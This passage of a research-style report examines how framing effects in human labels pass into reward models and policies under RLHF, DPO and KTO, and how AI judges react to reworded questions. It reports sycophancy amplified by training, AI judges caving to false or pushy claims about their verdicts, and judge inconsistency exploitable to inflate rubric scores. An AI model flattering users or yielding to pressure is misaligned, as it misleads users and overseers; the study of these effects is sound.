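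### Why more labellers don't remove the effect

Hiring more labellers makes the estimate of each share more precise. Under gain wording, the standard error of the observed share is about 4.5 percentage points with 100 labels and about 0.45 points with 10,000. But the estimate approaches 72%, the share that gain wording produces, rather than the share we would see if wording had no influence on people's choices.

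Careless mistakes shrink the sure answer's lead but can't reverse it unless labellers are wrong more than half the time. If labellers press the wrong button on a random 10% of items, the 72% falls to about 68%, and the lead falls from 0.94 to 0.74. A framing effect can reverse the lead because it moves many labellers in the same direction.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* shows algebraically that if a fraction f of the labels comes from conditions that shift the preference by δ, the pooled preference shifts by fδ, however many labels there are. Correlation between labellers doesn't change that shift, but it makes the estimate less precise. In the paper's worked example, 1,000 labellers in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as about 48 independent labellers.

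Majority voting, a common way of combining labels, would make a framing effect worse. Suppose five independent labellers judge each item and the developer keeps only the majority verdict. The sure answer would win the vote on 86% of items with gain wording and 7% of items with loss wording, so the framing gap would grow from 50 to 79 percentage points before any training began. The verdicts would also look cleaner than the individual labels because voting hides the disagreement.

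If every label comes from the same wording, the dataset can't show whether the wording affected the labels. A developer who sees 72% of labellers choose the sure programme under gain wording can't tell whether the wording strongly affected their choices or whether 72% would prefer that programme under any description. The usual check, predicting labels held back from training, wouldn't help because those labels share the wording. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method can detect hidden context by estimating a range of scores for each answer, but it needs the context to vary, so it couldn't detect the effect of a constant wording.

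### When the reward model sees the wording

If the prompt includes the wording, the reward model can learn a separate lead for the sure answer under each version. This lead is ln(0.72/0.28) = +0.94 under gain wording and ln(0.22/0.78) = −1.27 under loss wording. With enough labels of each kind, the reward model then reproduces the labellers' framing effect exactly, and the mixture of wordings in the dataset no longer matters.

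How much of this reaches the policy depends on β, the weight of the KL penalty that ties the policy to its starting model. Let q be the policy's probability of recommending the sure programme, and suppose it only ever gives these two answers. Moving a little probability from the gamble to the sure answer raises the average score at a rate of Δr, the sure answer's lead. It also raises the penalty, at a rate of β times the logarithm of the policy's odds, q/(1 − q), divided by the starting model's odds. At the best policy the two rates are equal, so

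q/(1 − q) = reference odds × exp(Δr/β),

where the reference odds are those of the starting model. Since Δr is the logarithm of the odds in the labels, exp(Δr/β) is simply the label odds raised to the power 1/β.

With β = 1 and even reference odds, the policy's choices match the label shares. A smaller β exaggerates the majority, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They calculate that at β = 0.1, a majority of more than 70% becomes more than 99%, which they call preference collapse. The table applies the formula to the 1981 percentages and, in the last column, to the smaller gap from the 1999 meta-analysis.

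| β | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Framing gap (1981 shares) | Framing gap (1999 shares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 35% | 27 points | 11 points |
| 1 | 72% | 22% | 50 points | 22 points |
| 0.5 | 87% | 7% | 79 points | 42 points |
| 0.25 | 98% | under 1% | 97 points | 70 points |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | almost 100 points | 97 points |

Optimisation can therefore turn a moderate framing effect into an almost total one, but it can also shrink the effect. If the reference policy is equally likely to choose either option, a small β pushes every share away from 50%. The gap between the two shares widens when they lie on opposite sides of 50%, but can narrow when they lie on the same side. In Kühberger's invented example, a third of people choose the sure option under gain wording and a tenth under loss wording. With β = 0.25, these shares become 6%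 and almost zero, and the gap falls from 23 points to 6. A test of that policy would find little sensitivity to wording, even though the labels used to train it were much more sensitive.

The size of the gap also depends on the starting model. If the starting model recommends the sure programme 90% of the time under either wording, a policy trained with β = 1 will recommend it 96% of the time under gain wording and 72% under loss wording, a gap of only 24 points. With β = 0.25, the gap would be 94 points. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from the language models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the starting model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's probability. They suspect that differences in length are responsible, since each additional word usually makes a text less probable. The odds between two recommendations may be more even than the odds between two particular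 texts, because a model can phrase each recommendation in many ways.

Developers often use values of β well below 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a popular method, DPO, that trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model but aims at the same best policy. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) describes 0.1 as the standard default for DPO. Even lower values can improve results. In tests of an online version of DPO in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the best quality rating rose from 357 Elo points at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002. At a value that low, the formula would turn even a slight majority into near-certainty.

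But the formula describes the end point of ideal training. Real training usually stops earlier, which limits the amplification, though Xiao and colleagues note that it doesn't change the target. When there is a separate reward model, the effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score is equivalent to halving β. A reward model that overfits its labels and exaggerates the score gaps between options can therefore amplify a framing effect even when β seems large enough to prevent it, and a larger β would help correct for this.

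In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained language models to favour one side of everyday questions about cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. The favoured side became more dominant as training went on or as the KL penalty weakened, and the effect carried over to questions about work and family that were not in the training data. The models also got worse at arguing for the other side when told to. If this applied to framing, a user might find it hard to correct a policy's preference for one framing by asking it to consider the other. In the main runs, however, every label favoured the same side, so the results don't show how much training would amplify a 72% majority.

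Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied answers, so that the policy gives each answer as often as the reward model predicts labellers would prefer it. In the disease problem, the policy would still inherit the labellers' framing gap of 50 percentage points, but training would not widen it.

### When the wording is part of the answer

A policy controls how its answers describe a risk, though not how users word their prompts. Suppose every answer to the lung cancer patient recommends surgery, but half of the starting model's answers give the number of survivors after five years and half give the number of deaths. If 60% of labellers prefer the survival wording, the reward model learns to score it ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. With β = 0.1, the best policy would still always recommend surgery, but it would use the survival wording 98% of the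 time, so patients would almost never read the number of deaths.

The 60% is invented. It can't be calculated from the 1981 percentages, because each student compared two options in the same wording, so nobody compared "200 saved" with "400 die". The percentages also can't be used to work out whether a policy would score best by recommending the sure programme in terms of survivors or the gamble in terms of deaths. Labels that compare differently worded answers would be enough to determine both.

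Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a result that covers any measurable trait of an answer, including its wording. Let g equal 1 if an answer uses survival wording and 0 if it doesn't. With β as the weight of the KL penalty, as above, the best policy uses survival wording more often than the starting model by

Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)],

where both the covariance and the average run over the starting model's answers to the prompt. A positive covariance means that answers with survival wording tend to carry more of the weight exp(r/β), which grows steeply with the score.

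The formula implies that training can make a wording more common even if labellers don't care about it. If the better-informed answers also happen to describe outcomes in deaths, death wording will become more common because it accompanies good advice. If the starting model never varies its wording, the covariance is zero and training can't change how often a wording appears. When β is small, a few answers with exceptionally high scores can largely determine the result, so the wording with the higher average score doesn't always become more common.

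Some developers skip the further training, generate several answers and show the user the one with the highest score. This can also amplify the effect of wording. If the starting model uses each wording half the time and nothing else affects the score, the best of four answers will use the higher-scoring wording about 94% of the time, because the other wording wins only when all four answers use it. This holds however small the gap in scores is, so even a slight preference could determine the wording of almost every answer.

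Shapira and colleagues tested their account on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest, as their account predicts. This is good evidence that a gap in reward predicts whether a trait will increase or decrease, but the study didn't test whether reward models have such a gap between survival and death wording.

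A framing test that varies only the user's wording would miss this kind of change, because the policy could give the same recommendation every time. To detect it, a tester would have to count how often the policy's own answers describe outcomes as gains and how often as losses.

### How Kahneman–Tversky Optimization differs

In all of these cases, the framing effect comes from the labels. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) instead deliberately builds a value function like that of prospect theory into the training method. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (*KTO*, 2024) designed it for labels that mark a single answer as good or bad, which are cheaper to collect than comparisons.

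For an answer y to a prompt x, KTO computes r = ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which measures how much more likely the policy has become to give that answer than the starting model was. It compares r with a reference point z₀, based on how far the policy has moved from the starting model overall. Training then maximises the average of

λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) for good answers, and λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) for bad ones.

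The logistic curve σ replaces prospect theory's power of 0.88, which made training unstable. Like the original curve, σ flattens out as gains and losses grow. The weights λ_D and λ_U can represent loss aversion, but both are 1 by default, so good and bad answers count equally unless the developer changes them.

In KTO, a gain is an increase in the probability of an answer relative to the reference point, and a loss is a decrease. These gains and losses are unrelated to any lives saved or lost in the answer's text. Like other methods, KTO can make the policy sensitive to wording if the labels depend on it, but its objective doesn't encourage that sensitivity if they don't.

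Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO's curved value function helped. On a set of maths problems, one model scored 53.5% after KTO, 42% after a version of KTO with a straight-line value function, and 40% after DPO. They also proved that DPO belongs to the same broad family of training methods as KTO. These results concern how well a model learns from feedback, and they don't show that a model trained this way takes on human attitudes to risk.

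KTO differs from DPO in how it handles contradictory labels, and hidden wording would produce many of them. With 60% gain briefings, 52% of labels favour the sure answer. At β = 0.1 this multiplies its odds by about 2.2, so if the starting model favours the gamble by three to one, the best DPO policy will recommend the sure programme only 43% of the time. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO can favour a minority answer in this way, whereas a KTO update with equal weights makes the majority answer relatively more likely. That is probably an improvement for ordinary disagreement, but here the sure answer has a majority only because 60% of the briefings counted survivors. By following the majority more closely, KTO would also make the model's recommendations reflect the developer's choice of briefing more closely.

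## Do human labels on AI answers, and reward models trained on them, show framing effects?

There is less evidence about framing effects in people who label AI answers than in people choosing a health programme. Researchers have varied the phrasing of requests, the question labellers answer and the screen layout. Nobody appears to have given labellers the same risky choice worded once as gains and once as losses, then compared their labels.

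### Do people rate reworded requests the same way?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many preference labels don't record a preference. They place labels on a range from non-attitudes, given by people who have no opinion but have to answer, to genuine preferences, which stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings. In between are constructed preferences, which people assemble on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A labeller may also misread the task, producing what they call a measurement artifact. On this account, a framing effect is a sign of a constructed preference, because the wording affects which considerations come to mind.

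Labels can be unstable even when the wording stays the same. In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI answers from 1 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where someone gave the same exchange scores that differed by at least 15 points. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, though they accept that the two can look identical in the data.

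The researchers studied wording using PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. They found seven pairs of similar requests and judged the two versions equivalent in three of them.

| Request | Mean harm, version A | Mean harm, version B | People whose two ratings differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
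| Finding weaknesses in a closed-source app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Across the three pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. For the app request, the differences went in both directions and nearly cancelled, so the means were only about one point apart. Only the reactor request showed a sizeable shift in one direction, the kind that would persist in a large dataset.

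The reactor requests may not be equivalent, though. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A reader could reasonably take the first for sabotage and the second for reckless engineering. In the Goldman Sachs pair, one version asks about senior executives in general and the other about the chief executive, so the second isn't a rewording of the first. A single researcher decided which pairs counted as equivalent.

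These figures also lack a baseline because nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice. We can't tell how many ratings would have moved by 30 points if the wording had stayed the same. In PRISM, the same person's scores for near-identical exchanges were at least 15 points apart in about 20% of 683 pairs. In PluriHarms, 29% of paired ratings for equivalent requests were more than 15 points apart. The tasks differ too much for us to subtract one figure from the other, but ordinary inconsistency could explain much of what looks like sensitivity to wording.

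The paper's main result is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. This doesn't measure framing effects, because it doesn't compare different wordings. The paper counted annotators as inconsistent if their ratings of different requests on one theme, such as self-harm, varied a lot compared with random groups of their own ratings. An annotator who carefully separated mild requests from dangerous ones within a theme would also count as inconsistent.

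On average, the more consistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. Whatever the reason, keeping only the more consistent annotators' ratings would push some borderline requests over the threshold. In simulated panels of five, 17 verdicts flipped when every member came from the more consistent half, and 11 when every member came from the less consistent half. The choice of labellers therefore affects verdicts on harm, but whether wording affects them is a separate question.

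Ghafouri and colleagues also asked 15 people to rate the harmfulness of two pairs of reworded requests on a scale from 1 to 100. Ratings shifted by an average of 17.7 points between wordings, and the shift was statistically significant for one pair (p = 0.025) but not for the other.

This survey is very weak evidence. With two tests, there is about a 5% chance of at least one p-value that low even if wording has no effect. The published figures are also hard to reconcile. Only two participants (about 13%) shifted by 15 points or more on either pair, yet the average and spread imply that the mean for one pair moved by at least 26 points. Even if those two had moved across the entire scale, the other 13 would have had to move by an average of more than 14 points in the same direction. The survey's materials include the app request, whose mean moved by only about one point among the 90 people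 who rated it in PluriHarms.

### Does the question put to labellers change their choice?

Anthropic's harmlessness labellers picked the more harmful of two answers, so the developers had to reverse the labels. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes a project that asked workers the same question. Its researchers reversed the labels by training a model to give lower scores to more harmful answers.

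The conversation also continued from whichever answer the worker chose. Bai and colleagues wanted workers to be able to trick the assistant as thoroughly as possible, so the harmlessness conversations tended to get worse as they went on, while the helpfulness conversations tended to get better. They came to believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. For that reason, rather than any concern about framing, they advised others to have workers mainly choose the better answer.

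People may not treat "which is worse?" as the opposite of "which is better?". *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) cites research on choices between two holidays, one with many attractions and as many drawbacks, the other unremarkable in both respects. People asked which they would prefer tended to pick the first holiday, and so did people asked which they would cancel.

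Something similar could happen with AI answers. Suppose one answer to the lung cancer patient gives detailed survival figures but makes a risky suggestion, while the other blandly recommends talking to a doctor. If labellers looked for merits when asked for the better answer and for faults when asked for the worse one, they could pick the detailed answer both times. Reversing the "worse" labels to get preferences would then favour the bland answer, contradicting the "better" labels.

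A change of instructions can also shift labels for good reasons. For *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues told labellers to prefer thoughtful harmless answers over evasive ones. They suspect that this lowered the scores of a model trained to be both helpful and harmless, and raised those of a model trained only to be helpful. Because the criterion was new, even labellers with stable preferences would have changed their labels.

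The most direct experiment on the question frame comes from Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught participants the rules of a grid game in which a delivery vehicle gains and loses points, then showed them pairs of short paths. All participants learned the same scoring rules, so the researchers knew what they were supposed to value. Only the question differed between the three groups of nine people:

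- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The answers can differ, because a vehicle that picks up a coin may score more in the short run than one that heads straight for the goal. Asking about immediate outcomes moved choices slightly towards the path with more points so far (p < 0.05). Asking about decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because people already tended to judge paths by the quality of the decisions. The significance test compared individual labels, but only nine people gave each set of labels, so the test probably overstates how certain the result is.

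The small shifts still affected the reward functions that an algorithm learned from the labels. For both reworded questions, these reward functions led to near-optimal play more often than those learned from the neutral question, as long as the algorithm assumed the style of choice that the rewording encouraged.

In a follow-up with ten people per group, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random location, which made some moves a gamble. Neither reworded question had a significant effect in the intended direction. "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up, but its only significant effect was to shift people towards judging the quality of the decisions.

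These experiments show that the question labellers are asked can affect their labels, but they don't show a framing effect in the strict sense. A good decision can turn out badly, so a consistent person may give different answers about decisions and outcomes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, in which winning is better than losing but buying a ticket is still a poor decision. The distinction is important for advice about risk, because a labeller who knows that a patient died after surgery might mark down the answer that recommended it when asked about outcomes, but approve of the same answer when asked whether the advice was sound.

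### Do labelling conditions leave a mark on the trained model?

Researchers can test this by training a separate model on the labels from each condition. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, did this for the layout of the labelling screen. They randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts and had each group label the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. One layout put both categories on a single screen. The other four either used two screens per tweet or had people go through all their tweets once for each category.

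The layout changed how people labeled the tweets. They marked 26.8% as hate speech when hate speech and offensive language were on one screen, but 33.5% when they went through all the tweets for hate speech first and then again for offensive language. The share marked as offensive varied from 51.6% to 59.0% across layouts.

Kern and colleagues then trained versions of BERT, a language model often used to classify text, on each set of labels. The models' predictions differed between layouts, but less than the labels did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between layouts ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 for the majority hate speech labels and from 0.75 to 0.84 for the models' predictions. Training probably averaged out some of the labellers' random disagreement.

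The effect on the labels is clear, but the evidence that it carried through to the models is weaker. Each model should have done best on test labels collected with its own layout if it had learned habits specific to that layout, but it didn't. There is also no baseline for how much two models would disagree if different people had labelled the tweets with the same layout.

Layout and wording are different, but Kern and colleagues connect them through survey research. They note that people respond differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertising on television than when asked whether it should "allow" it, which is an example of polarity framing. Labels on AI answers could similarly differ depending on whether a project asks if an answer should be blocked or if it should be permitted.

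### Do reward models respond differently to positive and negative prompts?

Christian and colleagues tested ten open reward models, nine of them from the top twenty on RewardBench, a public ranking. They gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the reply. A token is a unit of text that a model reads, such as a word, part of a word or a piece of computer code. Each vocabulary contained about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. Scoring all of them meant the results didn't depend on which replies the researchers thought to try.

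The models' scores differed widely, even between two models from the same developer. One gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder" and its lowest mostly to slurs and words about violence. The other scored "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code.

The researchers then replaced "greatest" with "best" and with "worst". To measure how the models' scores varied with emotional tone, they used a published list that rates words from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). For each model and prompt, they fitted separate lines relating score to tone for the positive and negative words. A steeper line means the model's scores change more with tone among those words.

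With "greatest", the line for positive words was steeper in eight of the ten models, and with "best" it was steeper in nine. With "worst", the line for negative words was steeper on average, but it was steeper in only five of the models.

Christian and colleagues compare this switch to human framing effects, but the comparison is loose because the greatest thing ever and the worst thing ever aren't two descriptions of the same thing. A good reward model should score replies to the two prompts differently, and it should make finer distinctions among the replies that could be right. For the greatest thing ever, "love" is a better answer than "nice", while "murder" and "headache" are both wrong and it hardly matters which scores lower. For the worst thing ever, "murder" is a good answer and "headache" a weak one. The switch is therefore roughly what we should want from a reward model, and half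 of the models didn't show it.

The models didn't treat "worst" as the inverse of "best", for a similar reason. A reward model scores how good a reply is, not how good the thing it names is, so it can consistently give a fragment of code low scores on both prompts. Many tokens scored badly on both because they don't answer either question. Others scored well on one prompt but badly on the other. A few scored well on both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own).

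A closer test of framing would use two prompts with the same correct answer. For example, a reward model could score the same two recommendations after a prompt that gives the number of survivors and after one that gives the number of deaths. If its ranking changed, the wording would have to be the cause.

Christian and colleagues also suggest that the models' greater sensitivity to positive words may come partly from how developers collect labels. Labellers usually pick the better response, which could leave reward models less able to distinguish between bad ones. This is possible, but the study didn't test it by varying the labels. When a consistent labeller picks the better of two responses, that also identifies the worse one, so the reward model would learn the same thing if labellers were asked to pick the worse response instead. The suggestion therefore depends on labellers being inconsistent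 in the way the holiday research describes.

A reward model usually starts as a language model trained on ordinary text, so some of the sensitivity may come from that training rather than from the labels. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on the same language model ranked tokens slightly more alike, even after accounting for their positions on RewardBench. The reward models also tended to score common words higher, which suggests that the earlier training still influences the reward.

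If a reward model has learned to penalise violent words such as "killers" and "massacres", it might also penalise an answer that gives the number of patients who die instead of the number who survive. The low scores for violent words can't settle this, because they come from one-word replies about the greatest thing ever. Scoring the same medical advice in both wordings could settle it, and would be easy to do with open reward models.

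### How many wrong labels can a reward model absorb?

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether labellers notice when someone swaps their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from Anthropic's 2022 data and explained some of their choices. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for an explanation showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." In 91% of the 200 swaps, the participant didn't object.

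One person had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the "morning star" by linking the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed them the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and they defended that answer as specific and accurate.

This result is weaker evidence against the labels than it seems. The page showed only one answer, so people could notice the swap only by remembering a text they had just read. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the written explanation mentioned it, so anyone who noticed but didn't say so was recorded as having missed it. Some explanations drew on the answer the person had originally chosen. Still, people with strong preferences would presumably have objected more often. The experiment suggests that many of these preferences were weak enough for wording to influence, but it didn't test this because it never changed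 the wording.

Wu gave fifteen AI judges a similar test, calmly telling each model that it had chosen the answer it had rejected. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. Much of their success in detecting the false claim depended on being able to reread their own reasoning. When the first reply contained only the choice, four models accepted the claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Open disagreement had a much larger effect, with the median model giving in 91% of the time when a user correctly stated its choice but said the other answer was much better.

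The last experiment measured how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu took about 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data, flipped a random share of the labels, and trained reward models on the result. The main measure was the reward margin, the average difference in score between the chosen and rejected answers on test pairs with unflipped labels. Halving the margin required flipping 16% of the labels for DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters, and 33% for Gemma-2-2B, which has two billion.

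Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were flipped. DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% flipped and reached the chance level of 50% only when half were flipped.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts this, since random errors in fewer than half the labels shrink an answer's lead without reversing it. A developer who checks only accuracy would miss this shrinkage, even though smaller leads have less influence on the policy.

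Framing effects are systematic, so they can do more damage than the same number of random label changes. The table starts with labels collected under gain wording and compares the effect of switching to loss wording with that of flipping the same number of labels at random. The switch changes a net 50 of every 100 labels with the 1981 percentages, and 22 of every 100 with those from the 1999 meta-analysis.

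| Labels | Share for the sure answer (1981) | Its lead | Share for the sure answer (1999) | Its lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain wording | 72% | +0.94 | 63% | +0.53 |
| Gain wording, with 50% or 22% flipped at random | 50% | 0 | 57% | +0.29 |
| Loss wording | 22% | −1.27 | 41% | −0.36 |

Random label flips weaken or erase the preference for the sure answer, but loss wording turns it into a preference for the gamble. We therefore can't use Wu's thresholds of 16% and 33% to judge how much framing a reward model can tolerate.

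Framing effects would also be concentrated in a small part of the dataset. Suppose one comparison in 100 concerns a risky choice, and loss wording reverses half of those labels. Only 0.5% of all labels would change, which would hardly affect the average margin, but the reward model could still learn to score the gamble higher on risky choices in general.

Wu's targeted flips come somewhat closer to this situation. Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, which are the closest calls, and this nearly destroyed the reward signal. DeBERTa then preferred a different answer from the uncorrupted model on 40% of test pairs, compared with about 20% after the same number of random flips and 23% after flipping the 30% of pairs with the largest margins. If wording mostly sways people on close calls, as seems likely, random flips would understate the damage from framing. But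 reversing every close call is much more extreme than any framing effect measured in people, and it affects all topics, not just risky ones.

The corrupted reward models were also worse at selecting answers. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, had the corrupted models pick the best from varying numbers of them, and scored the picks with the uncorrupted model. With half the labels flipped, picking from more answers was no better than choosing at random. The corrupted models' own scores still kept rising, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the selection was working.

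### The missing experiment

No study appears to have trained matched reward models on gain-worded and loss-worded labels of the same risky choices, although the methods for doing so exist. Researchers could randomly assign each labeller to one wording, as Kern and colleagues did with layouts, and ask everyone to compare the same two answers, one recommending the sure option and the other the gamble. The answers would need to be worded neutrally, without reference to gains or losses, so that only the prompt differed.

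The labelling would be fairly easy. If the true gap were 22 percentage points, about 80 labellers per wording would give an 80% chance of detecting it on a single problem. Training a reward model would take many more problems, because the model might memorise a small set.

The researchers would then train one reward model on each set of labels and test both on new problems. If they removed the wording from the models' inputs, they could see whether the wording the labellers saw is enough to change which option the models favour. If they instead kept the wording and trained another model on both sets together, they could see whether that model learns to switch its recommendation with the wording. They would also need to train two models on labels that different people gave under the same wording, to tell a framing effect from ordinary differences between two groups of labellers.

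## Do AI judges change their verdicts when the question is reworded?

Researchers have tested the question frame far more thoroughly in AI judges than in people, partly because a model can answer thousands of versions of a question with no memory of the previous one. Most of this work uses polarity framing, which reverses the question so that a consistent judge has to switch between "yes" and "no".

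### Asking whether a property holds, then whether it doesn't

Hwang and colleagues gave 14 language models 3,300 items from four tasks. The tasks were to judge whether an answer was true, whether a response to a jailbreak prompt gave usable help towards a forbidden goal, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a sentence was grammatical. Each model judged every item once with a positive question ("is the ANSWER truthful?") and once with its negation ("is the ANSWER not truthful?"). It wrote one sentence of reasoning and then "Yes" or "No".

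Inconsistency is the share of items on which a judge answers "yes" to both questions or "no" to both. Acquiescence is the share of "yes" answers across both questions, minus 50%. A consistent judge says "yes" to exactly one question in each pair, so its acquiescence is zero however many of the comments are toxic. But an inconsistent judge can also score zero if its double "yes" and double "no" answers are equally common, because acquiescence is half the difference between their shares.

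| Judge | Average inconsistency | Jailbreak task | Toxicity task | Acquiescence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5.7% | 6.7% | 3.2% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.8% | 10.7% | 2.1% | −1.4 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 7.9% | 5.5% | 3.2% | +2.4 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 41.1% | 7.4% | +2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 26.4% | 12.7% | 70.9% | −3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.5% | 63.0% | 44.9% | −18.2 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 66.3% | 80.1% | 34.2% | +0.2 |

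Every model gave contradictory answers on some items. All four LLaMA models leaned towards "yes" and all four OpenAI models towards "no", while the Qwen models were split. These leanings were mostly small, but Qwen 2.5 3B's scores imply that it answered "no" to both questions on nearly half of the items. LLaMA 3.2 1B had almost no leaning but gave contradictory answers on about two thirds of items, more than random guessing would produce. Larger models generally did better, though Qwen 2.5 14B was far worse on toxicity than the 7B Qwen model.

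Random variation explains little of this, at least for GPT-5-mini, the one model the researchers checked. Its verdicts differed on only 0.8% of items across three runs with identical prompts.

Answering "no" to both wordings may sometimes be defensible. A mildly rude comment might be neither toxic enough to call "toxic" nor clean enough to call "non-toxic". This defense is weaker for "truthful" and "not truthful", where GPT-5 still gave contradictory answers on 5.6% of items. The reasons GPT-5 gave could also conflict. One response described a video game glorifying violence against civilians. GPT-5 judged both that the response provided actionable guidance, because it included specific design elements, and that the response avoided doing so, because it was only a generic description.

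A leaning like this can change rubric scores. Suppose a judge checks 100 medical answers for a mention of the risk of dying in surgery, and for five of them it says "no" both to "Does the answer mention this risk?" and to "Does the answer omit this risk?" Those five answers fail under the first wording and pass under the second. A developer could therefore make the same assistant look better by wording the criterion as a mistake to avoid.

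Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested negation, not gain–loss framing, so their results don't show how the judges respond to gains and losses.

### Separating the verdict from the word and its position

Hwang and colleagues always listed "Yes" before "No" in their prompts, so their results can't show whether a surplus of "no" answers comes from the verdict, the word or its position. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) designed an experiment that can distinguish these three causes.

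Huang's study used 20 moral dilemmas, mostly from a 2025 study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder that documented the yes–no bias. In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule for the greater good and the other follows the rule. Huang ran 1.35 million trials on ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 23 configurations that differed in the amount of reasoning requested. The main results use 18 dilemmas, because two about a vet triggered refusals in some models. The models gave their own moral opinions rather than grading AI outputs, but safety checks often use the same yes/no format.

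The experiment first measured each model's stance with numerical ratings instead of a yes/no question. The model rated how acceptable each course of action was on 24 question forms, which varied the scale, the wording, which end of the scale meant "acceptable" and which course the question described. Its stance, θ, is its average rating of the rule-breaking course minus its average rating of the rule-following course, and ranges from −1 to 1. Estimates from different forms typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21, so the ratings gave a fairly stable reference.

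Next, Huang asked "Do you APPROVE" of the rule-breaking course and "Do you OPPOSE" it, changing only the verb. The contrast between the two is

P("yes" to approve) − P("no" to oppose).

The score is 0 for a consistent model, −1 for one that always answers "no" and +1 for one that always answers "yes". It is twice Hwang and colleagues' acquiescence measure, so GPT-5's −1.4 percentage points would be about −0.03 here.

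Huang repeated both questions with the options reversed, as "no or yes", to separate the pull of a word from the pull of its position. Reversing the options changes the sign of the position's pull but not the word's, so the average of the two contrasts measures the pull of the word, and half their difference measures the pull of the position. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the contrast was −0.91 with "yes" first and about −0.48 with "no" first, which gives a pull of −0.70 towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards the last option.

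This still doesn't separate the word "no" from the act of rejecting, so the last step replaced the words with letters. In some versions "A" meant yes and "B" meant no, and in others the reverse. Huang crossed the two verbs with the two letter assignments and the two printed orders, making eight versions. Averaging over all eight cancels out the model's stance, because "yes" to "approve" and "yes" to "oppose" mean opposite things. It also cancels out any preference for a letter or position. Huang calls any remaining tendency to give the affirmative answer verdict attachment.

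### Surface habits and a hidden preference

The largest yes–no biases came mostly from the answer word and its position. Sonnet 4.5 had the largest contrast, but its verdict attachment was only +0.04, with an interval that included zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar, with a contrast of −0.74 and a verdict attachment of +0.03. A developer who took Sonnet 4.5's answers at face value would think it disapproved of nearly everything, but it also declined to oppose nearly everything. Sonnet 4.5's exact figures are less certain than they look, because only 43% of its sets of four yes/no versions had usable answers to all four.

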